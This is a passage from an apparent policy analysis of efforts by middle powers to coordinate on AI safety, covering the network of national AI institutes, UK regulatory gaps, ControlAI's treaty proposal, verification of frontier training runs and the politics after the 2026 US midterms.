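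The board did not yet exist on 3 December, when Solomon was still saying that somebody needed to set it up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Its declared supporters include The Future Society, CeSIA and the campaign group Pour Demain, which asked EU leaders to back it in the open letter that Uuk summarises. Reports of Solomon's talks do not name any government that has agreed to join.

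### The network of national institutes

National AI institutes have worked together since November 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint tests, including some in several languages. The Paris declaration gives the network a role in making test results comparable and available to more countries.

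The network cannot demand access to a model, and neither can most of its members. The main exception is the AI Office, which represents the EU. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found ten gaps in the country's protection. Among them, Britain has no statutory powers to get access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous model. If Parliament closed these gaps, Britain could contribute much more to any group it joined.

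Members could also divide the work, so that one inspects and another penalises. If AISI found a dangerous flaw and shared its evidence, the AI Office could use that evidence to justify its own evaluation and perhaps a fine. But developers might then stop giving AISI access. The network therefore has to choose between openly helping regulators and keeping the access that makes it useful to them.

Some governments are working in pairs instead. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate on compute, defence, AI security and international governance. Two governments can agree faster than 20, but they can withhold access only to a much smaller market.

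### Treaty proposals

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes giving national institutes the powers they lack by turning them into independent regulators. These regulators could enforce safety standards on any company whose models exceed set levels of training compute and general ability. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also asks governments to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

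A treaty binds only the states that join it. Members could police one another fairly well, because a large training run is hard to hide from a government that can inspect the data centre. But middle powers host little of the training that worries them. They would have to monitor American and Chinese laboratories from outside, using chip sales, satellite images, electricity use and whistleblowers. These methods could reveal a very large data centre, but they would seldom show what a company was training there unless an employee talked.

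Some employees of frontier AI developers might be willing to report violations. BetaKit reported that at a private meeting in Ottawa in June, a policy advocate who had recently visited California said people working on frontier models there were very concerned about the pace of development. The advocate said they wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they doubted that the American government was acting in good faith. This account is second-hand and the speaker is unnamed, but it suggests that the whistleblower channels promised in Paris could be worth setting up.

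If the members detected a forbidden project, they would still have to stop it. For this, ControlAI and Conjecture rely on the threat of sabotaging digital infrastructure, a threat Leicht considers unworkable. The two organizations want middle powers to use it to deter even the United States from building superintelligence.

Carrying out that threat could hurt the members badly, since many of their hospitals and ministries run on American cloud services. Washington might also treat it as an attack and go well beyond tariffs in response. Washington would offer members far more to desert than the $350m in the five-state example, because it would be protecting its leading industry and not just escaping a testing rule.

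### Whether shared rules can wait for a friendlier Washington

Leicht doubts that any of these efforts will change what American developers do. He argues that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects, and he does not expect even a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation of American AI companies. The record so far supports him, as there is no public evidence that the September call or the Paris declaration has made a developer change or delay a model.

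Leicht also thinks the attempts do harm. Safety advocates have announced that they want to constrain the United States through foreign laws and treaties, and he believes this makes Americans more hostile even to mild agreements. A middle power that uses its bargaining strength on a rule for everyone's benefit has less left for its own needs, such as access to models. He would rather governments built defences against AI misuse and strengthened their own economies. He accepts that middle powers might influence AI development again one day, but only from a stronger position.

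How much acting as a group would hurt middle powers probably depends on what they do. There is no public sign that Washington has punished a country for signing either document, perhaps because neither is a threat to anybody. A shared form for reporting incidents would use up very little bargaining strength, but an embargo or a joint market ban would use up more and invite retaliation.

Supporters of international rules reply that a text agreed now will be ready when the politics changes. Leicht, who has heard this argument from the campaign for "red lines" on AI at the UN, is not persuaded. Finance offers a precedent, though. The G7 created a modest Financial Stability Forum in 1999, and when the 2008 crisis made governments want something stronger, they expanded it into the Financial Stability Board within months. But the United States had belonged to the forum from the start, so nobody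 had to persuade it to join an organisation that others had designed to restrain it.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. EU officials hoped that a weaker Donald Trump would make a global agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Henna Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

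The midterms changed less than that suggests. Trump remains president until January 2029. Presidents negotiate treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so a narrow Democratic majority could not approve one on its own, even under a willing president. Congress could write a shared definition of an AI incident or a standard test report into American law without a treaty, but Trump could veto the bill. Rules that both parties already accept have the best chance. In September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman asked for something similar at the same meeting, so at least one large developer would have trouble opposing such rules.

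Governments will soon have another chance to agree on one. In November the UN's secretary-general urged them to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026). Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he hopes to broker a global agreement while Britain holds the presidency. The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so Burnham is more likely to win agreement on a common incident report than on a right to inspect laboratories.
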